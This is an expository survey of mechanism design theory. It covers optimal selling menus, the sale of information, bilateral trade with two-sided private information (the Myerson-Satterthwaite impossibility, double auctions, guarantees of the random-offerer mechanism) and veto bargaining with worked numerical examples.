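Some well-known distributions have short optimal menus. For two goods with independent values, Wang and Tang prove that four items, including the option to buy nothing, are enough if the values are uniformly distributed, and that six are enough for a class that includes exponential distributions. Offering only the pair, at one price, is optimal if both values have the same distribution and its density falls by at least 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in value.

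In *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting*, Thirumulanathan (2026) studies independent values whose densities never decrease, and varies the lowest value buyers place on each good. If both minimums are high, the seller should offer only the bundle. With values uniform on $[c, c+1]$, a minimum of 1 is high enough. If one minimum is high and the other low, the seller should sell the goods separately and price the first so that everyone buys it. For example, if the first good is worth between \$3 and \$4 and the second between \$0 and \$1, the seller should charge \$3 for the first and \$0.50 for the second.

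The pattern reverses when the buyer can use only one of the goods. In *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025) used a neural network to guess the best mechanism in small cases, then proved their results for any number of goods. With values uniform on $[0, 1]$, the seller should put the same price on every good, about 0.577 if there are two. With values uniform on $[c, c+1]$, a single price is optimal only if $c$ is below a threshold, which is 1 for two goods according to their equation. Above the threshold, nearly every buyer should get a good, and the seller needs to find out how much each buyer cares which one. Offering one of the two goods at random for a lower price can help, because this option appeals mainly to buyers who hardly mind which they get.

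Large menus are often optimal in theory, but shops offer short ones. Lahr and colleagues suggest this is because each extra item costs something to design, price and explain. They prove that the best menu grows as these costs fall, and that for generic populations it grows without limit as the costs approach zero. They cite Amazon's cloud-computing service EC2 as an early example of this growth. It offered one type of virtual server in 2006 and now lists more than 1,300 in a single region. This isn't clean evidence for their theory, because servers of different sizes also cost different amounts to run, and a competitive market would offer some of that variety too.

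A seller who chooses a larger menu always gains from it, but buyers can lose. In another of their examples, 70 per cent of buyers value a product's two features at 0.8 and 0.2, and the other 30 per cent value each feature at 1. With only one product on sale, the seller offers both features for 1 and everyone buys. Once a second version becomes cheap enough to add, he sells the first feature alone for 0.8 and raises the price of the full product to 1.8. His revenue rises from 1 to 1.1, while buyers' average gain falls from 0.3 to 0.06. The sum of the two falls from 1.3 to 1.16 because most buyers no longer get the second feature.

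### Selling information

A seller of information may want a large menu even when buyers differ in only one respect. For example, a lender deciding whether to make a loan might gain \$100 from the right decision and nothing from the wrong one. A lender's type is the probability she gives to repayment. Half of the lenders are confident and put it at 80 per cent, and the other half are wary and put it at 30 per cent. A complete report, which reveals whether the borrower will repay, is worth \$20 to a confident lender, who would otherwise lend and be wrong 20 per cent of the time. It is worth \$30 to a wary lender, who would otherwise refuse and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The best single price is \$20, which both types pay.

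Suppose the seller also offers a partial report that flags four out of five future defaulters and never flags anyone else. It is worth \$16 to a confident lender, because it prevents four fifths of her mistakes. A wary lender would refuse the loan anyway, so a flag doesn't change her decision. She benefits only when she lends to an unflagged borrower, and some of those borrowers will default. The partial report is also worth \$16 to her. The seller can therefore charge \$16 for the partial report and \$30 for the complete one, earning \$23 per lender instead of \$20.

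The partial report is worth four fifths of the complete one to the confident lender but only about half of it to the wary one, so the seller can use it to attract the confident lender without tempting the wary one. This would not work with a bicycle, because a four-fifths chance of winning one is worth four fifths of its value to every buyer. Again, the seller earns more but total gains fall, here from \$25 to \$23 per lender, and the lenders keep none of them.

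Lenders usually have more than two choices, since they can also lend less, ask for collateral or raise the interest rate. Each choice changes which information is useful to whom. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the largest menu a seller may need grows at least in proportion to the number of choices, even if there are only two states of the world and a buyer's type is a single probability.

Their proof uses a simple bound. Any buyer who chooses a report from a menu would also buy the complete report at the same price, since it is worth at least as much to her. So the complete report, sold alone at its best price, earns at least as much as any one item on the menu, and a menu of ten reports can earn at most ten times what the complete report earns alone. Bergemann and colleagues then construct cases with $m$ choices where the ratio of the best menu's revenue to the complete report's grows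 in proportion to $m$. The number of items on that menu must therefore grow in proportion to $m$ too.

Selling only the complete report is still optimal in some cases, such as when there are two states and two choices and buyers' beliefs are distributed symmetrically around even odds. Whenever there are two choices, selling only the complete report earns at least half of the maximum.

### Options that nobody chooses

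The menus described so far sort buyers by their private information. Babaioff, Grofman and colleagues (2026), in *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods*, found that menus can also be useful when the buyer's values are public. In their model, two sellers offer substitutes to one buyer. The first seller commits to a menu, and the second responds. If both could only post prices, the first would earn the difference in value between the goods if his were better, and nothing otherwise.

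If the goods are equally valuable and the buyer must visit the first seller first, the first seller can earn about 37 per cent of the good's value by offering lotteries, instead of the nothing he would earn with a single price. He needs to offer a continuous range of lotteries, though the buyer takes only one. The cheaper lotteries make it unprofitable for the second seller to cut his price, because the buyer would then switch to one of them. If the buyer may visit the sellers in either order, a single price becomes optimal again once the first seller's good is worth more than about 3.15 times the other. The advantage of lotteries also depends on the first seller committing to them before the second seller acts. When the sellers choose their mechanisms at the same time, and neither picks at random among mechanisms, both earn only what they would with posted prices.

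### Do sellers offer menus in practice?

*Do sellers offer menus of contracts to separate buyer types?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment with 954 participants that tested whether real people find these menus. In a 2013 working-paper version, Hoppe and Schmitz call it the first direct test of the basic theory that they know of. Each seller made one take-it-or-leave-it offer to one buyer, with no repeat rounds. The seller could offer good A, good B or a menu of both. Half of the buyers valued A at 100 and B at 40, and the other half valued A at 40 and B at 30.

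In theory, the seller should offer A for 90 and B for 30, which earns him 60 on average. Selling only A would earn at most 50. In a second version of the experiment, low-value buyers would pay up to 70 for A instead of 40, so the best offer was A alone for 70.

Of the 104 sellers in the first version, 71 per cent offered a menu, compared with 37 per cent of the 92 sellers in the second. Some of these menus were harmless but unnecessary. Even sellers who knew their buyer's type, and so had no reason to offer a choice, offered a menu in 19 to 40 per cent of cases. But 66 of the 74 menus in the first version had prices that should lead the two types of buyer to choose different goods. Most buyers chose accordingly, with 80 per cent of those with high values buying A and 64 per cent of those with low values buying B.

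Prices were well below the prediction. The average menu offered A for 58 and B for 23. With the two types of buyer weighted equally, sellers earned about 32 from menus and about 27 from offering A alone. Sellers chose their own offers, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the sellers who chose each kind. In the second version, sellers earned slightly less from menus (about 45) than from A alone (about 46).

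To test whether sellers had miscalculated or had expected buyers to refuse a stingy offer, Hoppe and Schmitz repeated the experiment with a computer as the buyer and told sellers that it would maximize its profit. The share of menus in the first version hardly changed, at 75 per cent, but the average price of A in those menus rose from 58 to 79. Nearly half of the menus were now within two points of the theoretical prices, whereas only one seller had come that close with human buyers. Much of the shortfall therefore came from caution about human buyers. Sellers had some reason for it, since 28 per cent of buyers with low values had refused the menu.

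Refusals also changed the effect of private information on total gains. In the first version, hiding the buyer's type from the seller reduced the average total gain from 28 to 19 when her value was low, as the theory predicts. In the second, it raised the average from 79 to 93 when her value was high, which the theory rules out. Sellers who knew they faced a high-value buyer often asked for more than 70, and several buyers refused. Sellers who did not know mostly asked for 70 or less, and nearly all high-value buyers accepted.

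## 1983 to 2026: bilateral trade when buyer and seller both hold private information

In the sales described so far, everyone knew what the good was worth to the seller. Usually, the lowest price he would accept is also private. In Myerson's example of a mediator, the seller's value is \$0 or \$80 and the buyer's is \$20 or \$100, with all four combinations equally likely. A sale would benefit both sides unless the seller's value is \$80 and the buyer's is \$20. At a single price of \$90, two of the three beneficial sales take place, but a seller with a value of \$0 does not trade with a buyer with a value of \$20. The question is whether a mediator could achieve all three sales with a different mechanism.

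The price would have to be at most \$20 when the seller's value is \$0 and the buyer's is \$20, and at least \$80 when their values are \$80 and \$100. The remaining case is a \$0 seller and a \$100 buyer. A \$100 buyer who claims \$20 buys half as often but pays only \$20, so she stays honest only if the price in this case is at most \$40. A \$0 seller who claims \$80 sells half as often but gets \$80, so he stays honest only if the price in this case is at least \$60, which means no price keeps both of them honest.

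Allowing payments without a sale doesn't make all three sales possible. A \$100 buyer who claims \$20 gets the object half the time, and it is worth \$80 more to her than to a \$20 buyer, so she must gain at least \$40 on average from reporting truthfully. The same is true of the \$0 seller. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the two sides together need \$40 on average, but the three sales create only \$35. A mechanism can achieve at most about \$33.33, by letting the \$0 seller and the \$20 buyer trade two times in three. The price of \$90 yields \$30.

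Full efficiency is sometimes possible when the buyer and seller each have only a few possible values. For example, the seller's value might be \$0 or \$60 and the buyer's \$40 or \$100. Every beneficial sale then takes place, and nobody gains by lying, if the price is \$40 when the values are \$0 and \$40, \$50 when they are \$0 and \$100, and \$60 when they are \$60 and \$100. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that full efficiency is impossible when values vary continuously over overlapping ranges.

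### The budget inequality

Let $s$ be the seller's value for the good, which we call his cost, and let $b$ be the buyer's value. The two are independent, and each has a continuous, positive density on an interval. If the intervals overlap, the theorem says that no mechanism can produce a sale exactly when $b > s$ while meeting three conditions:

- each party expects to do best by being honest if the other is honest;
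- each type expects to gain at least zero from taking part;
- nobody outside the bargain puts in money.

The proof turns these conditions into one inequality. Let $x(s,b)$ be the probability of a sale. As Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, restate the result, some set of payments makes $x$ work if and only if keener buyers and cheaper sellers trade at least as often as others on average, and

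$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(b) - \psi(s))\,x(s,b)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $\phi(b)$ is the buyer's virtual value, calculated as in the sale of one good, and $\psi(s) = s + F_S(s)/f_S(s)$ is the seller's *virtual cost*. A sale costs the seller $s$ and also raises the rent of every seller with a lower cost, since a lower-cost seller could claim that his cost was $s$. There are $F_S(s)$ such sellers for every $f_S(s)$ sellers with cost $s$. The whole expression is the most money that could be left over on average after every type has received its rent. If it is negative, someone has to subsidise the trade.

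Efficient trade runs an expected deficit. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost both range over $[0,1]$. A buyer with value $b$ trades with probability $F_S(b)$, so by the envelope formula her rent is $\int_0^b F_S(t)\,dt$, which is the entire expected gain from trading with her. By the same argument, the seller's rent must also equal the entire gain. The two rents add up to twice the gains from trade, so the shortfall equals those gains. If the ranges overlap only in part, the shortfall is smaller but still positive. It disappears if the lowest value is above the highest cost, because buyer and seller will then always accept any price in between.

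Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) point out in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that an outside subsidy makes efficient trade possible. Whenever the buyer's value $b$ exceeds the seller's value $s$, the buyer pays $s$, the seller receives $b$, and an outsider covers the difference. Neither party's report affects the price that party faces, so both report honestly. If they signed up before learning their values, the outsider could recover the subsidy through entry fees, since each party's expected gain equals the expected subsidy. But a buyer who already knew that his value was low would refuse to pay the fee.

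### Both values uniform

When $s$ and $b$ are both uniform on $[0,1]$, the *first best*, meaning the largest total gains with no private information, is 1/6. The budget inequality becomes $\mathbb{E}[(2b - 1 - 2s)\,x] \ge 0$, so the average gain per sale must be at least 1/2. Under efficient trade, half of all pairs trade and the average gain is only 1/3. Dropping the sales with the smallest gains raises the average while losing the least total gain. If only pairs with $b - s \ge k$ trade, the average gain is $(1+2k)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $k = 1/4$. The probability of a sale is then 9/32, and total gains are 9/64, the *second best*, meaning the most that any mechanism can achieve with private information.

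Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple procedure that reaches it, the *double auction*. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium the buyer bids $\frac{2}{3}b + \frac{1}{12}$ and the seller asks for $\frac{2}{3}s + \frac{1}{4}$. They then trade exactly when $b - s \ge 1/4$, with the buyer bidding at most $b$ and the seller asking for at least $s$.

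We can check the seller's side. He faces bids distributed uniformly between 1/12 and 3/4. If he raises his asking price $a$ slightly, he loses sales on which he would have earned $a - s$, but the price rises by half the increase on all bids between $a$ and 3/4. The two effects balance when $a - s = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} - a\right)$, or $a = \frac{2}{3}s + \frac{1}{4}$.

The double auction has other equilibria. In one, each side names a price of 1/2 if a sale at that price would be profitable, and otherwise names a price that rules out a sale. This amounts to a fixed price of 1/2, and the two sides gain less in total.

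If the seller makes a final offer instead, he asks for $(1+s)/2$ and the buyer accepts with probability $(1-s)/2$. Total gains are 1/8, the same as at a fixed price of 1/2.

| Mechanism | Probability of sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second best (double auction) | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |
| Seller's final offer | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 75% |
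| Buyer's final offer | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 75% |

In each of these mechanisms, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so the average gain per sale is 1/2. The double auction yields a larger total gain only because it produces more sales. The seller still prefers to make a final offer, which earns him 0.083 on average, compared with 0.070 in the double auction.

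### Why the seller still names a price

No mechanism earns the seller more, on average over his possible costs, than naming his own price. The buyer's average payment cannot exceed the average of her virtual value over the sales that take place, so the seller's profit is at most the average of her virtual value minus $s$ over those sales. This bound is largest when he sells whenever her virtual value exceeds his cost. In the uniform case, he would sell when $2b - 1 > s$, which a price of $(1+s)/2$ achieves. If the virtual value sometimes falls as $b$ rises, Myerson's averaging method leads to the same conclusion.

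Williams (1987), in *Efficient Performance in Two Agent Bargaining*, studied mechanisms that maximize a weighted sum of the two parties' average gains. If only the seller's gain counts, a take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller is optimal, and likewise for the buyer. Equal weights give the second best, which is the mechanism with the largest total average gain that private information allows.

A seller who picks the mechanism after learning his cost might prefer the double auction to making a price offer. In the uniform example, a seller with a cost of 0 earns 9/32 from the double auction and only 1/4 from his own price. If the buyer went on bidding as before, all sellers with costs below about 0.146 would prefer the double auction. But if only these sellers proposed it, she would infer that the seller's cost was low and bid less. The limit on the seller's profit also applies to this smaller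 group, so they cannot all gain by switching to the double auction. Once the buyer knows that she faces one of them, no mechanism can earn the group more on average than their own price offers do.

The choice of a mechanism can reveal what the person choosing it knows, which economists call the *informed principal* problem. A take-it-or-leave-it price avoids this problem because the buyer compares the price only with her own value, so her beliefs about the seller's cost do not matter. Yilankaya (1999), in *A Note on the Seller's Optimal Mechanism in Bilateral Trade with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, showed that such a price remains an equilibrium choice when an informed seller may propose any mechanism. The argument requires both sides to be risk-neutral, their values to be independent, and the seller's information not to affect the good's value to the buyer.

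### When the seller knows what the good is worth to the buyer

The last of these conditions fails for many second-hand goods. Suppose a bicycle is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden crack, and only the seller knows which. A sound one is worth \$80 to him and \$100 to the buyer, and a cracked one is worth \$0 to him and \$20 to her. A sale would always create \$20 of value. But if the buyer offers \$80, she gets a bicycle worth \$60 to her on average, and so loses \$20 on average. She does best to offer next to nothing and buy only cracked bicycles, which earns her \$10 on average.

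Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, proved that the uninformed side can do no better than a single final offer. The reasoning resembles the one-price proof. The buyer's expected gain is linear in the probabilities of a sale, and a seller who values the bicycle less must sell at least as often, so the best rule is a cut-off, which a single price implements. If the buyer expects to lose at every price, then no voluntary mechanism can produce any trade without a subsidy, even when every sale would be beneficial. For example, if the seller's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the bicycle is always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, an accepted offer of $p$ brings her a bicycle worth only $\frac{3}{4}p$ on average.

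A menu can still be better for the two parties combined. Suppose the buyer offers the seller a choice between a certain sale at \$26.67 and a one-in-three chance of selling at \$80. The owner of a cracked bicycle is indifferent, and we can assume he takes the certain sale. The owner of a sound one would lose money on the certain sale, so he takes the lottery. Total gains rise from \$10 to \$13.33, but the buyer only breaks even, so she has no reason to offer this menu when a single low offer earns her \$10.

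If the informed side makes the offer, the price conveys information. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) works through a case where the good's quality is 1 or 2 with equal probability and each side's value is the quality times a private taste, uniform on $[0,1]$. Only the seller knows the quality. In one equilibrium, sellers who value the good at between 1 and about 1.91 all ask for the same price, about 1.96. Many of them would like to charge less, but then sellers of low-quality goods would copy them, and buyers would stop trusting the price. Total gains from trade are 1/6, compared with a possible 1/4.

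The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the seller occasionally learns that quality is very low, and in one equilibrium he sells only when he has learned this. As such cases become rarer, the share of the possible gains from trade that the parties realise falls towards zero.

### Fixed prices

The double auction works well only if both sides have the right beliefs about each other. A stricter requirement is that honesty be a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the other party reports. A price fixed in advance, which either side may refuse, meets this requirement. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that if neither side ever regrets taking part and the seller always receives exactly what the buyer pays, essentially the only other way to meet it is to choose the fixed price at random. Liu and colleagues note that the original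 proof covers certain classes of mechanism, including deterministic mechanisms and those where the probability of a sale varies smoothly. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker cite later work that extends the result to randomized mechanisms in general.

Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, give a short argument that neither party's report can affect the price in a deterministic mechanism. For any fixed report by the buyer, the price the seller receives cannot depend on his own report, or he would sometimes claim whatever value led to the best price. For the same reason, the price the buyer pays cannot depend on her report. Since the two prices are equal, neither can depend on either report.

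The condition that the two prices are equal rules out some combinations of sales. Suppose again that the seller's value is \$0 or \$80 and the buyer's is \$20 or \$100, and that a deterministic mechanism arranges a sale when the values are \$0 and \$20 and when they are \$80 and \$100. It must then also arrange a sale when they are \$0 and \$100. In that case the buyer can claim \$20, so she pays at most \$20, and the seller can claim \$80, so he receives at least \$80, which leaves the mechanism at least \$60 short.

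If those two other sales each happen only five times in eight, the parties have less to gain from lying, and the deficit disappears. But for reports in between, the mechanism may have to charge the buyer more than it pays the seller and destroy the difference. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker prove that, despite this waste, these randomized mechanisms can leave both traders better off than any fixed price does, by an arbitrarily large factor. They still cannot guarantee any constant share of the first best.

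A fixed price cannot guarantee any constant share of the first-best gains from trade. Fei (2022), *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade*, notes that exponential distributions are enough to show this. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value $b$ exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t}$, and the seller's cost $s$ is a large number $M$ minus a draw from the same distribution. A sale at price $p$ requires $s \le p \le b$. For every price between 0 and $M$, this happens with probability $e^{-M}$, and the average gain when it does is 2. The first best is $(M+2)e^{-M}$, so the best fixed price captures a share of $2/(M+2)$, which is a tenth when $M = 18$. The share is small because the beneficial trades are spread over a wide range of prices, and a single price allows few of them. A seller who makes his own offer can adjust it to his cost. Here he asks for his cost plus 1, which captures about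 $2/e$, or 74 per cent, of the first best when $M$ is large.

Fixed prices do better if the buyer usually values the good more than the seller does. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) recounts the economist Preston McAfee's result that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the first-best gains from trade.

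### What a final offer guarantees

A final offer by the seller can also waste nearly all the gains from trade. Suppose his cost is zero, and the chance that the buyer's value is at least $p$ is $1/p$ for every $p$ from 1 to 1,000,000. Every price in this range earns him 1 on average, so asking for 1,000,000 is as good for him as any other price. Total expected gains are then only 1, compared with 14.8 if he always sold. If the buyer made the offer, she would propose a price of zero and all the gains would be realised. In the mirror image of this example, the buyer's offer wastes nearly all the gains.

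This suggests tossing a coin to decide who makes the final offer, a procedure that computer scientists call the *random-offerer mechanism*. It always achieves at least half of the second best, a result that Fei credits to Brustle, Cai, Wu and Zhao (2017). Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, uses an identity that also explains this older result. With $\phi$ and $\psi$ as in the budget inequality, total gains plus the money left over equal, for any mechanism,

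$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(b) - s)\,x\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(b - \psi(s))\,x\big].$$

The first part is at most what the seller would earn from his own best offers, and the second is at most what the buyer would earn from hers. A mechanism that needs no subsidy has zero or more left over, so its total gains cannot exceed the sum of the two proposers' profits. The coin toss yields at least half that sum.

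For decades nobody knew whether any mechanism could guarantee a constant share of the first best, until Deng, Mao and colleagues proved in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) that the coin toss guarantees at least 1/8.23, about 12 per cent. Fei raised this to 1/3.15, about 32 per cent, with a short proof.

Fix a seller's cost $c$ and a share $\lambda$, and let $\mu(c)$ be the value exceeded by only the top share $\lambda$ of the buyers above $c$. Suppose a buyer with value $v$ offers the price $c$ for which $\mu(c) = v$. She might have a better offer, so the profit from this one is a lower limit on what she can earn. Fei shows that it equals $1-\lambda$ of the first best, minus the gains from trades between each seller and the buyers with values between $c$ and $\mu(c)$. The seller's profit limits the part subtracted. He could ask for any $v$ and earn $(v-c)(1-F_B(v))$, so $v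 - c$ is at most his best profit divided by $1 - F_B(v)$. Adding this up over the buyers between $c$ and $\mu(c)$ gives at most $\ln(1/\lambda)$ times his profit. Therefore

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{first best} \;\le\; \text{buyer's profit} + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda}\times\text{seller's profit}.$$

The same inequality holds with the roles reversed. Averaging the two shows that the first best is at most $\frac{1+\ln(1/\lambda)}{1-\lambda}$ times what the coin toss achieves. This factor is smallest, at 3.146, when $\lambda$ is about 0.318.

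In July 2026 Jo improved the guarantee from Fei's 0.3178 to $1/\pi$ (0.3183). In September Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised it to $1/e$, about 0.368, in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*. They rank buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up, so that each pair is a point in a square and the beneficial trades fill a region around one corner. They then shrink the region by a factor of $e^{-h}$ in one direction and $e^{-(1-h)}$ in the other, with $h$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, so its area always falls to $1/e$ of the original. The edge of the smaller region gives each seller a price to ask and each buyer a price to offer. With the right odds of choosing the seller or the buyer to propose, the proposer's expected profit is exactly $1/e$ of the first best, and profit-maximizing offers earn at least as much.

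The coin toss gets at least half of the second best, but it does not always get half of the first best. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, 2021) gives distributions for which it gets less than 0.495 of the first best. An AI-guided search by Cai, Gupta, Li and Mehta lowered the figure to 0.482, and Jo lowered it to 0.460. Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, lowered it to 0.43694. In their examples, every seller asks for the highest possible price, and the distribution of costs repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, so the losses at each scale add up. The best guarantee for one buyer and one seller therefore lies between 0.368 and 0.437. Bei and colleagues proved that $1/e$ is exact for markets with many buyers and sellers and restrictions on which trades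 can happen together, but their proof does not settle the case of a single pair.

### The second best guarantees exactly half

Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the second best is always at least half of the first best, and that no larger share holds for all distributions. Earlier results had placed the largest guaranteed share between 0.317 and 0.736.

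The proof first attaches a weight $\alpha$ to the money left over. By linear-programming duality, it is enough to find, for each $\alpha \ge 0$, a trading rule whose gains plus $\alpha$ times the money left over are at least half of the first best. The rule may run a deficit and may depend on $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues then reduce the problem to whole-number values and use a minimax theorem to choose the rule before knowing the buyer's distribution. A rule that works for every distribution must work when the buyer's value is certain to be $b$, so the problem splits into one inequality for each $b$.

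They satisfy these inequalities in order, starting with the lowest value. At each new $b$ they copy the trades from the previous value and, if the inequality fails, add trades with the lowest-cost sellers until it holds. But every trade added for one buyer raises the rents of all buyers with higher values, which makes the later inequalities harder to satisfy. To prove that the procedure never gets stuck, they suppose that it does, take the shortest case in which this happens, and show that a still shorter case would also get stuck, which is a contradiction.

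In the examples that come close to one half, many sellers have the lowest possible cost and many buyers have the highest possible value. Trades between these two groups generate surplus money, which subsidizes trades between each group and the ordinary types on the other side. No money is left to subsidize trades between ordinary buyers and ordinary sellers, which account for about half of the possible gains.

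The coin toss can fall to 0.437 of the first best or below, so final offers sometimes achieve less in total than the best mechanism. The gap between their worst cases is at least 0.063 and at most 0.132 of the first best.

These worst cases involve unusual distributions. A common restriction is that the buyer's *hazard rate* never falls, meaning that as the price rises, the remaining buyers drop out at a constant or increasing rate. Uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it. Under this condition, Fei proved that a seller's final offer alone guarantees $1/(e-1)$, about 58 per cent, of the first best. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) shows that the second best guarantees about 72 per cent under the same condition. It also shows that the second best guarantees 8/9 when each side has only two possible values. In Myerson's example, the second best reaches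 95 per cent.

### Gains from trade and total welfare

Many published guarantees are much higher because they measure *total welfare*, the value of the good to whoever ends up with it. This includes what the good was already worth to the seller. In the uniform example, the good is worth 1/2 to the seller on average, and efficient trade raises total welfare to 2/3. A ban on trade would therefore preserve 75 per cent of total welfare while eliminating all the gains from trade. A fixed price of 1/2 achieves 94 per cent of total welfare and 75 per cent of the gains.

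Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, proved that the best fixed price always achieves at least 0.738024 of the largest possible welfare, and that no higher figure holds for all distributions. They checked the proof by computer, and Jiang, Gao and Cai found the same number independently. In the worst cases, the buyer usually has an ordinary value but very occasionally an enormous one, so a fixed price excludes either sellers with higher costs, if it is low, or the ordinary buyer, if it is high. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that when buyer and seller draw their values from the same distribution, a price equal to the mean guarantees $(2+\sqrt{2})/4$, or about 85 per cent, of the largest possible welfare.

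Lin and colleagues also calculated what share of the possible gains a fixed price secures when those gains are small relative to the good's average value to the seller. If the two are equal, the best price secures at least 54 per cent of the gains. The guarantee drops to 36 per cent when the gains are a tenth of that value, and to 26 per cent when they are a hundredth. As that ratio shrinks further, the guarantee falls towards zero, but only at a logarithmic rate.

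Hagerty and Rogerson's result implies that 0.738 is also the limit for every mechanism that meets their three conditions. Dobzinski and Shaulker exceed it by letting the buyer make a final offer, subject to a minimum price. Without the minimum, buyers bid too low and the guarantee is $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent of total welfare. A well-chosen minimum raises it to at least 74.6 per cent. The seller still has a dominant strategy, since he only accepts or refuses, but the buyer now needs to know how the seller's costs are distributed. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) calculated in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* that the second best guarantees about 88.8 per cent of total welfare.

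## 1979 to 1989: single proposals and veto threats when Vetoer's ideal policy is unknown

When two parties bargain over a policy and no money changes hands, Proposer can offer Vetoer only a policy closer to her ideal. If he knows that ideal, he can work out how far he has to move, and she never refuses. If he doesn't know it and may make only one proposal, he is much like a seller naming a price. A proposal close to his own ideal is worth more to him if Vetoer accepts it, but she is more likely to veto it.

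The school superintendent in the 1978 model knows exactly which budgets will pass. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) make him uncertain about who will vote. He knows how likely each citizen is to vote, but a budget that most residents would accept can still fail if too many of its supporters stay home. In effect, the Vetoer is the median voter among those who turn out, and the superintendent cannot predict that voter's ideal policy.

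In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) examined 111 Oregon school districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. If superintendents had known voters' preferences and turnout, every budget would have passed narrowly, but voters in 42 districts rejected the first proposal. Of those districts, 25 passed a budget at the second attempt, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Not all of these defeats were misjudgements. Superintendents could try again, so it made sense to open with an ambitious budget, hope for a favourable turnout, and ask for less later.

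### The best single proposal

In the running example, Vetoer's ideal $v$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and she accepts a proposal $p$ if $v$ is at least $p/2$. The chance of that is $(2-p)/4$. Acceptance raises Proposer's payoff from $-1$ to $-(1-p)^2$, a gain of $p(2-p)$. His expected gain over the status quo is therefore

$$\frac{2-p}{4}\times p(2-p) \;=\; \frac{p(2-p)^2}{4},$$

which is largest at $p = 2/3$. Vetoers with ideals above 1/3 accept, so the proposal passes a third of the time, and Proposer's payoff is $-1 + 8/27 = -19/27$, or about $-0.704$. He would get $-0.583$ if he knew $v$.

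If Proposer insisted on his ideal of 1, his expected payoff would be $-0.75$. Lowering the proposal from 1 to 0.9 reduces his payoff by 0.01 with each Vetoer who would have accepted 1, but one in 40 Vetoers now accepts instead of refusing, and each of them raises his payoff by 0.99. Kartik and colleagues show that some compromise is always better for Proposer than none if, as here, he hardly minds a very small departure from his ideal.

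Vetoer refuses two thirds of the time. Most vetoes come from Vetoers with negative ideals, who prefer the status quo to any policy that Proposer would like better. But a quarter come from Vetoers with ideals between 0 and 1/3. A Vetoer with an ideal of 0.2, for instance, vetoes a proposal of 2/3, although both sides would prefer any policy between 0 and 0.4 to the status quo.

Vetoers with negative ideals do not affect what Proposer offers, because they refuse every positive proposal. In the solution by Kim and colleagues, the best proposal stays at 2/3 whatever the negative lower limit of the range. The share of these Vetoers does affect how often his proposal is vetoed. If ideals ran from $-1/2$ to 1 instead, the chance of a veto would fall from 67 to 56 per cent. This fits Cameron and McCarty's general prediction that vetoes are more likely the further apart the two sides' ideals are expected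 to be.

Private information raises Vetoer's average payoff from $-0.208$ to $-0.185$, but Proposer loses much more than she gains, so their total payoff falls from $-0.792$ to $-0.889$. Vetoes account for some of the waste, but some also occurs when proposals pass. Proposer and a Vetoer with an ideal above 5/6 would both prefer 1 to 2/3, so she has good reason to tell him her preference.

### What a veto threat can convey

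In *Veto Threats* (Matthews 1989), Vetoer sends Proposer a message before he makes his single proposal. The message is *cheap talk*, meaning that it costs her nothing and commits her to nothing, so she can still veto whatever he proposes.

Proposer cannot rely on Vetoer to report her ideal honestly. If he believed her, he would propose twice the figure she named (up to a maximum of 1), as in the 1978 model. A Vetoer with an ideal of 0.4 would get 0.8 if she told the truth, which is no better for her than the status quo. If she claimed an ideal of 0.2, she would get 0.4, exactly what she wants. Every Vetoer with a positive ideal would therefore do best to name half of it.

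She also cannot give him a rough idea of her ideal by choosing among several messages. Suppose different messages led to proposals of 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A Vetoer who asks for 0.7 rather than 0.4 must have an ideal of at least 0.55, halfway between them, so she would accept anything up to 1.1. Proposer would realise this and propose 1 instead. The same reasoning rules out every proposal below 1 except the lowest. Talk can therefore lead to at most two proposals: a compromise and Proposer's own ideal. Vetoers with negative ideals could send a separate message, but it would make no difference, since Proposer already ignores them when he chooses the compromise.

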